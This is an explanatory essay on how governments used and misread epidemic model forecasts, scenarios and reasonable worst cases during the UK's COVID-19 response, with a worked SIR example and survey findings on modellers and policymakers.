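# How policymakers use and misread model-based forecasts, from epidemics to AI

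## What is a model-based forecast, and how does it reach a decision?

A model-based forecast is a prediction derived from data about a system's present state and an explicit description of how the system behaves, usually a set of equations or a computer simulation. Governments use these forecasts to plan for epidemics, floods and economic downturns, and have recently begun to hear forecasts about artificial intelligence. The ministers and officials who act on a forecast have rarely built the model. They see a number, a graph or a sentence after several other people have summarised the results, and they may take it to mean something the modeller did not intend.

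The COVID-19 pandemic is an unusually well-documented case. In the UK, academic modellers supplied evidence to the government for two years. Their papers are public, and an official inquiry has questioned many of the people who wrote and read them.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Modellers distinguish between several kinds of statement that people would call predictions in everyday speech. Here is a made-up example of each, along with what we could learn by comparing it with later events.

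| Term | Example | What events can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcast | "Each infected person in London is now infecting between 1.1 and 1.3 others." | Whether the estimate was right, once fuller data arrive |
| Forecast | "There is a 95% chance that English hospitals will admit between 900 and 1,300 COVID-19 patients next Friday." | Whether the outcome fell in the range |
| Projection | "If infections keep growing at this week's rate, admissions will reach 2,400 a day in four weeks." | Little, if policy or behaviour has changed since |
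| Scenario | "If pubs reopen in May and contacts rise by a third, admissions will peak at 3,000 a day in July." | Little, unless the "if" came true |
| Reasonable worst case | "Hospitals should be ready for 5,000 admissions a day in January, in case restrictions fail." | Whether the plans were sufficient |

Forecasts in the strict sense reach only a short way ahead. SPI-M-O (2020), the modelling group that supplied the UK government with evidence on COVID-19, pointed out that people who will die of the disease in two weeks have probably caught it already. A forecast of deaths over that period depends on the course of the illness and hardly at all on behaviour. *A consensus of evidence* (Medley, 2022), a personal account of chairing the group, puts the limit at one or two generations of transmission, a generation being the time between one infection and the infections it causes. SPI-M-O's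 projections ran for three to six weeks and assumed that transmission would carry on as it was, so they were close to forecasts at first and closer to scenarios in the later weeks.

A reasonable worst case is a scenario with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Planners can use it to estimate how many hospital beds they might need, even if they don't believe it will happen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published a slide describing one that the government and the NHS used for planning in 2020. In that scenario, infections double once in August and once in early September, decisive action keeps them level until early November, and every intervention after that fails.

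Officials have not used the word "forecast" consistently. The UK government's *Chapter 5*, a modelling chapter with advice for future chief advisers, states that modelling is not forecasting. Yet SPI-M-O issued short-term forecasts, and Medley writes that its medium-term projections, though not formally predictions, generally proved reliable as quantitative forecasts. A minister who was told that modelling is not forecasting, and then received a dependable estimate of admissions three weeks ahead, could understandably be confused.

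### A small epidemic model

A forecast's dependence on its assumptions is easiest to see in the simplest epidemic model. This model, called SIR, divides a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, infected with it, or recovered and unable to catch it again. It assumes that everyone mixes at random. The eventual size of the epidemic then depends only on the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one case infects while everybody else is still susceptible.

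Let z be the share of the population that has caught the disease by the time the epidemic ends. Each of those cases made, on average, R contacts close enough to infect someone, and the contacts fell on people at random, so the average person received Rz of them. When chance events average Rz per person, the share of people who receive none at all is exp(−Rz). Those are the people who escape, and they also make up 1 − z of the population. Hence the final-size equation:

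z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

*Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) derives an equivalent result from the model's equations of motion. In February 2020, Gog had presented results of this kind to SAGE, the UK government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies.

Because z appears on both sides of the equation, one solves it by trial. If R is 2.5, a guess of 0.9 on the right-hand side gives 0.895, putting 0.895 back in gives 0.893, and the value settles there, so about 89% of the population catches the disease. If people halve their contacts, R falls to 1.25 and the same procedure gives about 37%. Hospitals would notice the drop in the peak, which is proportionally larger. Gog and Hollingsworth's formula gives a peak of about 23% of the population infected at the same time when R is 2.5, and about 2% when R is 1.25.

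The modeller assumed that people would halve their contacts; the equation doesn't determine whether they will. If they had cut contacts by a quarter, the answer would have been 76%, and if they had cut them by three-fifths, R would have fallen to 1 and there would have been no epidemic. A government might plausibly see any cut in this range, depending on what it orders, how far people comply and how many stay at home unprompted out of fear, so the result could be anywhere from three-quarters of the country to nobody.

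The 37% also depends on how long the restraint lasts. When that smaller epidemic ends, 63% of the population is still susceptible. If everyone then returns to their old habits, each new case will infect about 1.6 others (2.5 × 0.63) and a second wave can begin. Medley says of the first lockdown that a smaller first wave makes later waves more likely and larger.

The 89% figure assumes that nobody changes anything. Planners have good reasons to consider that case. SPI-M's *Minutes 8 February 2024* (2024) describe planning assumptions for a future pandemic in which neither spontaneous caution nor government action succeeds in reducing transmission, because one or more measures might not work. But the same assumption would be a poor forecast of what people will do when a dangerous disease is spreading.

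### Where the uncertainty lies

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. Early in 2020 nobody knew R for the new virus. Gog and Hollingsworth cite a pooled estimate of 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 3.9. According to the final-size equation, an unchecked epidemic would reach 64% of the population at the low end of that interval and 98% at the high end. If people halved their contacts, the gap would widen, because the epidemic would never start at the low end but would still reach 78% at the high end.

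Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form. The SIR model has no households, age groups or fading immunity, and a better estimate of R would not add them. In a planning paper, SPI-M-O (2020) attributed a disagreement between models from Warwick and Imperial College to both kinds of doubt. Warwick's model used a longer doubling time (a parameter) and lacked a full household structure. The group agreed to use a doubling time of 3.3 days when planning for the worst. Over three weeks, infections that double every 3.3 days grow about 80-fold, compared with 18-fold if they double every five days, the doubling time used in Imperial's earlier work.

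Modellers express some of this doubt as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. A forecaster is well calibrated if their intervals contain the outcome about as often as stated, so that about 95 in every 100 of their 95% intervals do. Establishing this takes a long run of forecasts. Modellers also use "calibration" to mean adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches past data. A model that fits past data closely can still produce prediction intervals that are much too narrow.

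An interval normally reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller has built into the model. The UK government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) wrongly told the public that the interval around each scenario "captures any and all uncertainty". If a model leaves out households, its interval does not account for the possibility that households matter. Comparing several models helps, which is why SPI-M-O sought at least two independent analyses of each question. But models that share an assumption will give similar results even if the assumption is false.

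### From the modelling group to the press briefing

In October 2020 four British modelling groups produced curves of the coming winter's epidemic. The process that brings such curves to the public starts with a question inside government. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) describes how SPI-M-O's secretariat, civil servants with scientific training, turned policy requests into questions that could be modelled. In this case the request concerned a new reasonable worst case. According to SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020), the groups assumed no further policy changes and more contact between people as winter came on.

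A modelling group may run a simulation thousands of times. It then gives policymakers a graph, a range and a list of the main assumptions. It does not report the versions of the model it never ran, or most of the modellers' private doubts about the model's structure.

At SPI-M-O, other modellers challenge the work, and the group agrees a consensus statement, which Medley says is largely written "by civil servants for civil servants". He considers the text more informative than the graphs. The group combined models statistically for its estimates of R and its medium-term projections, and otherwise identified what the models had in common. The reason for a disagreement is the easiest thing to lose at this stage. *Chapter 5* attributes the sometimes large differences between models mainly to their assumptions. A reader who sees only the resulting range will mistake it for statistical noise,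 when it may reflect different assumptions about how people will behave at Christmas.

SAGE then considers the modelling alongside virology, clinical medicine and behavioural science, and writes its own consensus. The Government Office for Science (2024), which supports SAGE, denies that this suppresses dissent and says the advice should often include the level of certainty and the reasons for it. Even so, SAGE may reduce a page of argument among modellers to a phrase about confidence.

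Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, chaired SAGE together and carried the advice to ministers. Much depended on what they chose to stress and what their listeners absorbed. Medley reports constant temptation and pressure to show less uncertainty to make decisions easier, and argues that advisers who give in become advocates. *Volume II* of the Inquiry's report on pandemic decision-making (Hallett, 2025) records Vallance's evidence that between March and May 2020 advice went directly into meetings at 10 Downing Street, but it was less clear how it was reaching the new ministerial groups. Minutes record that ministers received a forecast, but not whether they understood it. When counsel asked Whitty whether the government had failed to "get it" in March 2020, he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that this depended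 on what the words meant. He was content that ministers had received SAGE's information and knew of the urgency some of its members felt.

Ministers have to weigh the epidemic against jobs, schooling and liberty, which the modelling leaves out. They had little evidence about these to set against the epidemic forecasts. The Covid Inquiry found little evidence that substantive economic modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four UK nations, in a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

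The winter curves appeared at the televised briefing of 31 October 2020. The slide, in a copy kept by American Rhetoric, warned in capital letters that these were scenarios and not predictions or forecasts. Its heading described them as daily deaths in England "if no changes in policy or behaviour", but the modellers had deliberately explored a bad winter and assumed that people would mix more. The slide kept the warning but left out that assumption. *Chapter 5* criticises many news outlets for then concentrating on the most pessimistic of the four curves.

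Anyone could look up that assumption because SPI-M-O published its paper, but publication is not guaranteed in future emergencies. The Inquiry recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice at the earliest opportunity in a major emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The UK government (2026) replied that SAGE papers will appear "as and when appropriate", and that the government of the day should judge the risks of disclosure.

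### What decision-makers use forecasts for

Sometimes a forecast helps policymakers choose an action. In September 2020 the Australian state of Victoria was deciding when to relax its restrictions. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023) describes how the modellers kept 1,000 simulated epidemics that matched the cases seen so far and ran each forward with two different reopening dates. In the simulations, waiting two more weeks more than halved the risk of a resurgence. The government waited, then eased restrictions gradually from 28 September. The modellers are reporting on their own influence, and they say that other evidence counted too, but the model did compare the options the government was considering.

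A forecast can also help people understand a problem without including a recommendation. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues analyse the proposal to relax social distancing over Christmas 2020. If each case infects, on average, two others during the relaxation and 0.8 under lockdown, every day of relaxation takes five days of lockdown to undo. The ratio holds however many people are infected at the start, so a minister can learn from it without trusting any projected number of cases. Modelling for the UK's exit from lockdown in 2021 showed that the outcome depended on vaccine effectiveness and public behaviour, which were both still unknown. Advisers therefore recommended relaxing restrictions when the data allowed rather than on fixed dates.

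A forecast can also justify a choice that someone has already made. Medley, who spent two years close to the process, writes that in practice politics means deciding on a course and then proving the decision correct. This is one adviser's generalisation and doesn't show that any particular minister did this. The Inquiry made a firmer finding about public language. It concluded that repeated talk of "following the science" gave the misleading impression that decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice, and that this may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts received. The Government Office for Science objects to the slogan because it obscures who decides.

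The same graph can serve all these purposes in a single week, so a reader can't tell from its content which purpose it is serving. A more useful test is whether a different number would have led to a different decision. In Victoria it plausibly would have, because the case for waiting would have been much weaker if two more weeks had made no difference to the risk.

Governments also receive forecasts made without a formal model, in which an expert or a panel simply gives a probability. An expert can draw on things that no dataset records, such as how a particular ministry behaves under pressure. But nobody can rerun an expert's judgement with one assumption changed, or trace exactly which belief produced the number, as one can, at least in principle, with a formal model. Formal models still contain plenty of judgement. Modellers had to use their own for vaccine effectiveness before real data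 existed, and Medley recalls many early discussions at SPI-M-O that ended in "we don't know, but this is our best guess". However, modellers have to write some of that judgement down, so critics can find it.

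## What do modellers and decision-makers expect of each other?

Medley's account of SPI-M-O is one modeller's view of one country's system. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 people from 13 countries and jurisdictions about the use of models during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fifteen were academic modellers, three were independent scientific advisers, five were policymakers and four were senior figures in government, such as heads of public health agencies and chief scientific advisers. Each interview lasted about an hour.

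People's experiences seemed to depend most on how many modelling teams their country had and whether they worked together, and on how closely the government was involved with them. People in countries that were alike in these respects reported similar difficulties, even when the countries were on different continents or differed greatly in wealth. Hadley and colleagues used these features to sort the countries into five groups.

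| Modelling system | Example | Who explained the results to government |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of modellers with close links to government | Hong Kong | A senior epidemiologist |
| Several teams with close links to government | Kenya | The most senior modellers |
| Teams that work in isolation, with officials combining their reports | South Korea | An infectious disease specialist who was not a modeller |
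| Many modellers, with the main team inside government | Canada | The Chief Public Health Officer |
| A single team inside government | Peru | A director at the national disease control agency |

Hadley and colleagues found no single best arrangement, although isolated modellers in South Korea and Uganda struggled to find support. The sample was small, with two interviewees from most countries, and in five of the 13 countries they interviewed only modellers or only decision-makers. They also left out countries whose national governments made little or no use of modelling, so we can't learn from the interviews why some governments ignore models altogether.

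A larger survey concentrated on the people who receive forecasts. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, recruited 143 people, of whom 105 said they had taken part in discussions of COVID-19 policy, across 46 countries. They also interviewed 13 people and analysed 11 of the interviews. The respondents had used forecasts for six kinds of policy question:

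- what restrictions would achieve
- when to reopen, and whether herd immunity was near
- what the economic effects would be
- where to send beds, staff and equipment
- how to use vaccines
- how large the epidemic would become, and when it would peak

Early in the pandemic, people wanted to know how big the epidemic would be and whether restrictions would work. Then they asked about peaks and hospital demand, and later about the consequences of lifting restrictions.

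When Christen and colleagues asked what gave people confidence in a forecast, many of the answers concerned the modellers themselves. In high-income countries, 76% of respondents mentioned knowing the modellers' earlier work and 68% mentioned direct contact with them, compared with 62% and 46% in low-income countries. In high-income countries, 72% also said that an explicit presentation of uncertainty gave them confidence, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Interviewees also described officials who resisted models from abroad because outsiders had imposed them without consultation and the models didn't fit the local data.

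### How well did people understand the methods?

The survey also covered barriers to using forecasts, including whether respondents and their colleagues understood the modelling. In the detailed results, 32% of respondents in low-income countries, 22% in lower-middle-income countries and 15% in high-income countries had colleagues who did not understand the methodology. These results don't support the much larger gap reported in the abstract, which gives 47% for low-income and lower-middle-income countries together and 3% for high-income countries.

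The 3% comes from another question, about whether respondents understood the methods themselves. One of the 33 respondents in high-income countries said they did not. On that question, the figures for low-income and lower-middle-income countries were 21% and 26%, which add up to 47%. Someone may have added these two percentages instead of averaging them, then attached the result to the wrong question. This is a guess, but it would explain both numbers.

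In the two poorer groups combined, about a quarter of respondents (17 of 69) said their colleagues did not understand the methodology, compared with 5 of 33 in high-income countries. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The gap is much clearer for respondents' own understanding. About a quarter in the poorer groups said they did not understand the methodology themselves, compared with 3% in high-income countries. But we don't know how much of this gap reflects a real difference in understanding, rather than differences in willingness to admit ignorance or a high-income sample with more modelling experience.

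### What can these studies establish?

Christen and colleagues surveyed a convenience sample of people they could reach through professional networks, social media, emails and an event at a modelling conference in Bangkok. Officials whose ministries never use forecasts are unlikely to hear about such a survey, and even less likely to answer it, so the results will tend to overstate how much officials use forecasts and how familiar they are with modelling.

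Some of the groups were also tiny. Three of the 13 respondents in low-income countries (23%) valued explicit uncertainty. Even if those 13 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 50%. For high-income countries (18 of 25), it would run from about 52% to 86%. The difference between the two groups surveyed is probably not just chance, but 23% is a very unreliable estimate for officials in low-income countries generally.

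Both studies rely on self-reports, which are reasonably good evidence of what people expect, since expectations are hard to discover without asking. Self-reports can also reveal problems an outsider wouldn't have thought of, such as the resistance to foreign models. They are much weaker evidence of whether a forecast changed a decision. The survey's respondents were recalling events from several years earlier, and people tend to remember their own work as having mattered. Hardly any respondents were politicians, and Christen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed politicians' views.

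In *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluations of how useful models had been to decision-makers. They screened nearly 4,000 articles and selected 33, none of which contained an objective assessment of usefulness. In 31, modellers were reflecting on their own work, and only two presented the views of decision-makers.

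Rao and colleagues excluded a large body of work, including articles on specific COVID-19 restrictions, so they may have missed something. They also suspect that modellers seldom publish accounts of failed attempts to influence policy. Still, it's striking that such a large search found no systematic evaluation.

*Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making* reports a survey in which modellers from four European countries described 66 of their studies and said they believed 51 had supported official recommendations. Officials did not rate the same studies. The closest evidence from their side is an older US survey of 39 public health practitioners, conducted in 2015 and reported in *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018). Fewer than half of the practitioners used models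 in their work, and about a fifth had direct contact with modellers. The two surveys asked different questions in different circumstances, so the contrast between them proves little.

In a better study, officials might write down their plans before and after seeing a forecast. This would show whether the forecast changed their minds, but not whether the new decision was better.

### A number or a range

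Modellers usually report a range, but officials often have to make a yes-or-no decision. A British interviewee told Christen and colleagues that the issue was whether to order more tests or sign off vaccines, not how to interpret detailed estimates. A senior health official in Iceland said decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same".

Most respondents in high-income countries said that seeing uncertainty explicitly gave them confidence. I think this is compatible with the earlier finding, which could suggest that officials dislike uncertainty, and a made-up example shows how.

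Suppose a region's hospitals can care for 2,000 COVID-19 patients, and officials must decide whether to open a field hospital. If the forecast is 1,200 to 1,700 patients, they can leave it closed, and they would make the same decision from the midpoint alone. If the forecast is 1,600 to 2,400, they need the full range, because it shows that demand could fall above or below capacity. Modellers can tell whether the range matters to the decision only if someone has told them the hospitals' capacity.

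Modellers and officials both had regrets about how they handled certainty. Hadley and colleagues asked many of their interviewees to name their biggest mistake. One answer was that modellers had said too little about what they didn't know, and had let policymakers claim more certainty than the models justified. Another interviewee regretted being too pessimistic, while others regretted underestimating deaths or downplaying the models' predictions. Together, these answers give little guidance on whether to lean towards optimism or pessimism.

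### Hours or weeks

Academic research normally takes months, and a minister may want an answer the same day. Stuart Wainwright, who directed the Government Office for Science during the pandemic, compared SAGE with the international climate panel, which can spend years agreeing a consensus statement. "We have hours", he said, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023). SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and produced or considered more than 1,200 papers. Its support team grew from five people at the start to about 80 by the end of April 2020.

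When officials need answers quickly, modellers may have to use a simple model that they can run and check overnight, even if a more detailed one would be better in principle. One mistake reported to Hadley and colleagues was that some modelling groups struggled to recognise which kind of model was needed. But officials can't always supply data as quickly as they want answers. An interviewee in Madagascar told Christen and colleagues that there would have been no forecasting problems if the data had arrived on time.

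In the UK, much of the work fell on academics who already had other jobs. Wainwright said that almost 200 of them gave their time to SAGE for free, though the government later paid some universities to cover the academics' teaching. *Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) describes a March 2023 workshop where 27 members of the UK modelling community discussed their experience of this work. Participants spoke of "not being able to say no" and of teams that relied on one or two people for key tasks. People at all levels of seniority reported extreme overwork and burnout.

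The pressure also meant that teams didn't always have time to consider how effective their routine tasks were, or whether academics were the right people to do them. Some modellers had no access to the meetings where officials discussed their work, and felt they weren't kept up to date on news that affected it. Modellers who have never met the person making an unclear request will find it hard to clarify what that person needs.

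A year later, 14 of the 27 answered a follow-up survey. *Improving modelling for epidemic response* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54% of the answers about the workshop's 12 recommendations were "no change" and another 19% were "don't know", although several people saw more collaboration between universities and public health agencies. The respondents chose whether to answer and may have had unusually strong views. Few people who had left the field attended the workshop, though, so it may have missed some of the worst experiences.

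### Evidence or advice

Modellers can estimate what will happen under different government policies. Decision-makers may expect them to go further and recommend a policy, or at least warn of danger. Wainwright described a clear division of labour, in which SAGE gives scientific advice and ministers make the decisions, taking other evidence into account. In practice, people disagree about where a scientist's responsibility ends.

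Medley told the Inquiry that by the end of February 2020 it was clear to SPI-M-O that COVID-19 would overwhelm the NHS, according to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*. Andrew O'Connor, counsel to the Inquiry, pointed out that the minutes of SAGE's meeting on 25 February recorded only a need for reasonable worst-case planning for the NHS. He asked Medley, if the modellers had already realised what was coming, "why didn't you just say so?"

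Medley replied that he didn't think anyone was keeping it secret, and that the Inquiry should ask the people who wrote the minutes. He also said that the group needed clinical input to work out how badly the epidemic would overrun the NHS. A modeller might reasonably see the job this way, with the overrun already known and only its size left to estimate. But someone reading the minutes in government could not be expected to find an urgent warning in a request for worst-case planning.

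The way SAGE produced its minutes made this kind of loss more likely. Wainwright said his office very rarely sent them round for comment before issuing them. Participants occasionally asked for changes afterwards, but by then the Cabinet Office had a copy. The chief advisers also briefed ministers in person, so the minutes don't show everything ministers heard.

Some of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed regretted using worst-case scenarios to justify actions, or saw a danger in making models the main reason for a lockdown. Epidemic models may leave out the costs of a lockdown. Modellers in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Peru reported some work on costs or trade-offs, while interviewees said there was none in the UK, Colombia or France. So a British epidemic modeller who recommended a lockdown would have been relying on a judgement about costs that the modelling had not examined.

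### The policy question and the model's question

A minister might ask, "Can we reopen in March?" A modeller can't answer this without knowing how the government would reopen, what it would do if infections rose, and what result it would accept. Medley told the Inquiry that the government did not share this information with SPI-M-O during 2020. He thought this kept the group from helping as much as it could have.

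Medley argues that a policy-neutral model is impossible. The course of an epidemic depends on what the government does, so a modeller who doesn't know the government's plans has to guess them. "We can't put 'nothing' into the model", he said. Leaving policy out means assuming that the government will carry on as it is, whatever happens.

In a made-up epidemic, hospitals admit 250 patients a day and admissions double every week. If the government does nothing new, admissions will reach 4,000 a day after four weeks. But ministers may have privately decided to impose restrictions when admissions reach 1,000 a day, which will happen after two weeks. If the restrictions then halve admissions over the next two weeks, there will be 500 a day after four weeks. (This ignores the delay between infection and admission.) The two forecasts differ by a factor of eight, although the modeller's assumptions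 about the disease are the same in both.

The modeller could run both versions, and modellers often present several scenarios for this reason. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four undecided policies with three options each produce 81 possible scenarios, which is more than anyone will read. Someone has to choose a handful, and if the government gives no guidance, the modellers will end up choosing which options ministers see.

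Modellers could not infer what the government was trying to achieve even from a complete list of its policies. A slower reopening might produce a lower peak but require more weeks of restrictions. Whether that is better depends on how ministers weigh the two. Medley said the government had not told modellers what it would regard as a successful, or "less worse", outcome.

The situation improved in January 2021, when the Cabinet Office began sending people to SPI-M-O's meetings. The modellers gathered that success would mean avoiding a major surge over the next six months. They could then give usable advice, which was to lift restrictions slowly and in order, so that the effect of each step could be seen in the data before the next. Matt Keeling, another modeller who advised the government, also said that good dialogue with policymakers began in early 2021. Hadley and colleagues rate the UK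 government's involvement with modelling as high, partly because Cabinet Office officials regularly attended these meetings. But their rating covers the whole pandemic, and on Medley's account the officials weren't there for most of the first year.

openDemocracy describes the government as having withheld key information. That may be too strong. Medley also said that in February and March 2020 the strategy seemed to be taking shape "on the hoof", and that it wasn't clear what the plan would be. The strategy before the pandemic had been to have the epidemic in a single wave, and there was no other plan ready when ministers abandoned it. A government that has not settled its aims has none to share. Ministers may also have been reluctant to write down how many deaths they would accept, for fear that the figure would become public.

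The modellers were also in contact with government before 2021. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O with Medley, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she was mainly a "go-between", with plenty of access to the relevant civil servants from the start. The secretariat turned officials' requests into questions for modellers throughout. This is consistent with Medley's complaint, because an official can pass on a well-formed question without knowing what the minister intends to do with the answer.

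## Why are scenarios read as predictions?

Quoting a scenario's result without the assumptions it depends on turns it into a prediction. In four well-known British cases, those assumptions were dropped at different points between the modellers and the public, and in one case the modellers' own wording contributed to the misreading.

### Half a million deaths

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a paper on Covid-19, usually known as Report 9. Its most famous estimate was that 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if the government imposed no controls and nobody changed their behaviour. They called this combination unlikely. They assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of infected people would die. In their simulation, 81% of the population caught the disease. Multiplying 65 million people by 81% and then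 by 0.9% gives about 470,000, so these three numbers account for most of the headline figure.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths was a baseline for comparing policies. Another scenario mattered more to the government because it resembled the plan at the time, which was to isolate cases, quarantine their households and protect older people. Ferguson and colleagues calculated that these measures would roughly halve deaths, to about 250,000, but that patients would still need several times as many intensive care beds as the country had. The alternative was much stricter restrictions, which the government might have to maintain or repeat until a vaccine arrived.

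The UK locked down on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000 under the new measures. Some commentators took this as a retreat from half a million. The two figures assumed different policies, and he had to explain that his assessment of the disease hadn't changed. By the end of June more than 50,000 people in the UK had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates.

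The smaller number was a forecast of what would happen under the actual policy, and it was badly wrong. We can't check the larger number against the outcome, because it assumed the country would do nothing and the country did act. We can still check its assumptions, such as the fatality rate, which later estimates put close to 1% for England's first wave.

### Four thousand deaths a day

The highest curve on the slide of 31 October 2020 came from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge and peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day in December. The scenario's main assumption was that policy would stay the same, but England entered its second lockdown on 5 November. A defender of the slide could therefore argue that comparing the curve with actual deaths is pointless.

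That is a good defence of the peak, but not of the early part of the curve. The modellers had run it in early October, and it projected about 1,000 deaths a day by the day of the briefing. The real number was between 200 and 300. The lockdown can't explain this gap, because it hadn't begun. As with SPI-M-O's projections, the first few weeks were effectively a forecast, and this one was already wrong when the public saw it. The Cambridge group had produced lower estimates by then.

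The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, responded on 5 November. It complained that the government had used figures in public without promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind them, and that this could confuse people and undermine confidence. It did not rule on the model's quality. Its head, Ed Humpherson, later explained at a hearing on statistics and modelling that his office has no formal role in judging whether a model predicts well (transcribed in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). He said it expects the same openness about models as about statistics, because people use both in public debate simply as numbers.

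Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, pointed out that a perfectly transparent model can still rest on poor assumptions. Humpherson agreed that his office had concentrated on transparency and said he would be happy for Parliament to extend his remit. Publishing the assumptions would have helped an expert spot the outdated curve, but nobody was responsible for telling the public that it was already wrong.

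### Omicron

Scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant in late November 2021. By mid-December it was growing faster in England than the original virus had in March 2020. England was already under "Plan B", a fairly light set of restrictions that included working from home, and ministers had to decide before Christmas whether to add more.

On 15 December SPI-M-O (2021) agreed a statement based on models from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick. A table in it gave possible peaks under Plan B and under two stricter policies, which were based on steps in England's exit from lockdown earlier that year. In Step 2 shops had opened but households couldn't mix indoors. Step 1 was close to a full lockdown with the schools open.

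| Daily peak in England | Plan B only | Like Step 2 | Like Step 1 | What happened under Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 600,000 to 2 million | 400,000 to 1.5 million | 200,000 to 1 million | Not directly known; 212,000 confirmed cases |
| Hospital admissions | 3,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 1,500 to 5,000 | Just over 2,000 |
| Deaths | 600 to 6,000 | 500 to 3,000 | 200 to 2,000 | About 285 |

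At the 2022 hearing, Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP who once worked as a modeller in another field, read the Plan B ranges to Medley and gave the actual figures for cases and deaths. He didn't say whether those figures covered England or the whole UK, but England has about five-sixths of the UK's population, so the comparison changes little either way. The admissions figures come from the official daily counts. The Plan B range for deaths ran from about twice the actual number to about 21 times it.

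The comparison is less clear for infections. Comparing 212,000 confirmed cases with 2 million infections exaggerates the error, because confirmed cases include only the infections that tests found. Humpherson told the committee that case numbers reflect testing capacity as much as the pattern of infection, and both he and Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, preferred the national infection survey, which tested random households. Government slides from December 2021 assumed that tests were finding 38% of infections. If that was still true at the peak, 212,000 cases would correspond to about 560,000 infections, only slightly below the Plan B range. Testing became harder to get over Christmas, so the real number may have been higher.

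The statement labelled the table "not forecasts or predictions", but SPI-M-O made forecasts elsewhere in the same document. It considered it "highly likely", which it defined as 80% to 90%, that admissions would reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year. They finished the year near the top of that range. It also considered it "almost certain", or at least 95%, that without further measures infections would peak far above the level of January 2021. The statement also described 3,000 admissions a day as the minimum peak that the Plan B scenarios generally produced.

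A reader who has just read "almost certain" and "minimum" will find it hard to treat the numbers that follow as purely hypothetical. "Minimum" was especially unfortunate because SPI-M-O meant the lowest peak among the scenarios it had considered, but the obvious reading is that admissions could not peak any lower. Medley told the committee that modellers hope their lower case will look better than reality, "but in this case it did not".

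### From "scenarios" to "would mean"

The wording became firmer as it passed through government. SPI-M-O had written that Plan B scenarios "generally" led to peaks of at least 3,000 admissions a day. *SAGE 99 Minute*, the record of the next day's SAGE meeting, stated that modelling "indicates a peak of at least 3,000", while noting many uncertainties. Someone in government then prepared slides on the options, with data up to 16 December. According to these slides, SPI-M's consensus view suggested that sticking to Plan B "would mean" 3,000 to 10,000 admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day. The slides, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since published, listed the uncertain assumptions but dropped the note that the ranges were not forecasts.

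Another slide attributed to SPI-M an estimate that the peak would be "several times higher" than January 2021's. SPI-M-O had used this phrase to describe many of its worse model runs, not as a general estimate. According to a third slide, admissions would pass the January peak even in an optimistic scenario. But a few days later, Medley and five colleagues wrote in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021) that the projected waves ranged from smaller than the previous winter's to many times larger.

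The slides also seem to contain a mathematical error. SPI-M-O's growth rate of 0.4 per day is an exponent, so infections multiply each day by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. A footnote warned that such a high rate can't be read as 40% a day, but the slides used 40%. They started from 77,856 Omicron infections on 12 December and reached about 300,000 four days later, where a growth rate of 0.4 gives about 386,000. Over a week, infections grow about tenfold at 40% a day and 16-fold at a growth rate of 0.4. The 40% may have been derived from a doubling time of "around two days", which gives roughly that figure. Either way, using it made the epidemic look slower, even though the changes of wording made the outlook seem more certain.

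The slides gave epidemic outcomes in thousands of people but graded the overall economic impact in words. They rated the impact "medium negative" both for adding no restrictions and for closing parts of the economy. With no comparable figure for the economy, 6,000 deaths a day would dominate a discussion even among people who knew it was a scenario.

It is unclear whether ministers took the scenarios for predictions. The slides proposed a five-week intervention, but the Cabinet met on 20 December and added no restrictions. Medley inferred that the people making the decisions "did not believe that those were predictions". This is plausible, but ministers could also have made the same decision because they read the ranges as predictions and disbelieved them.

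### Was Omicron as severe as Delta?

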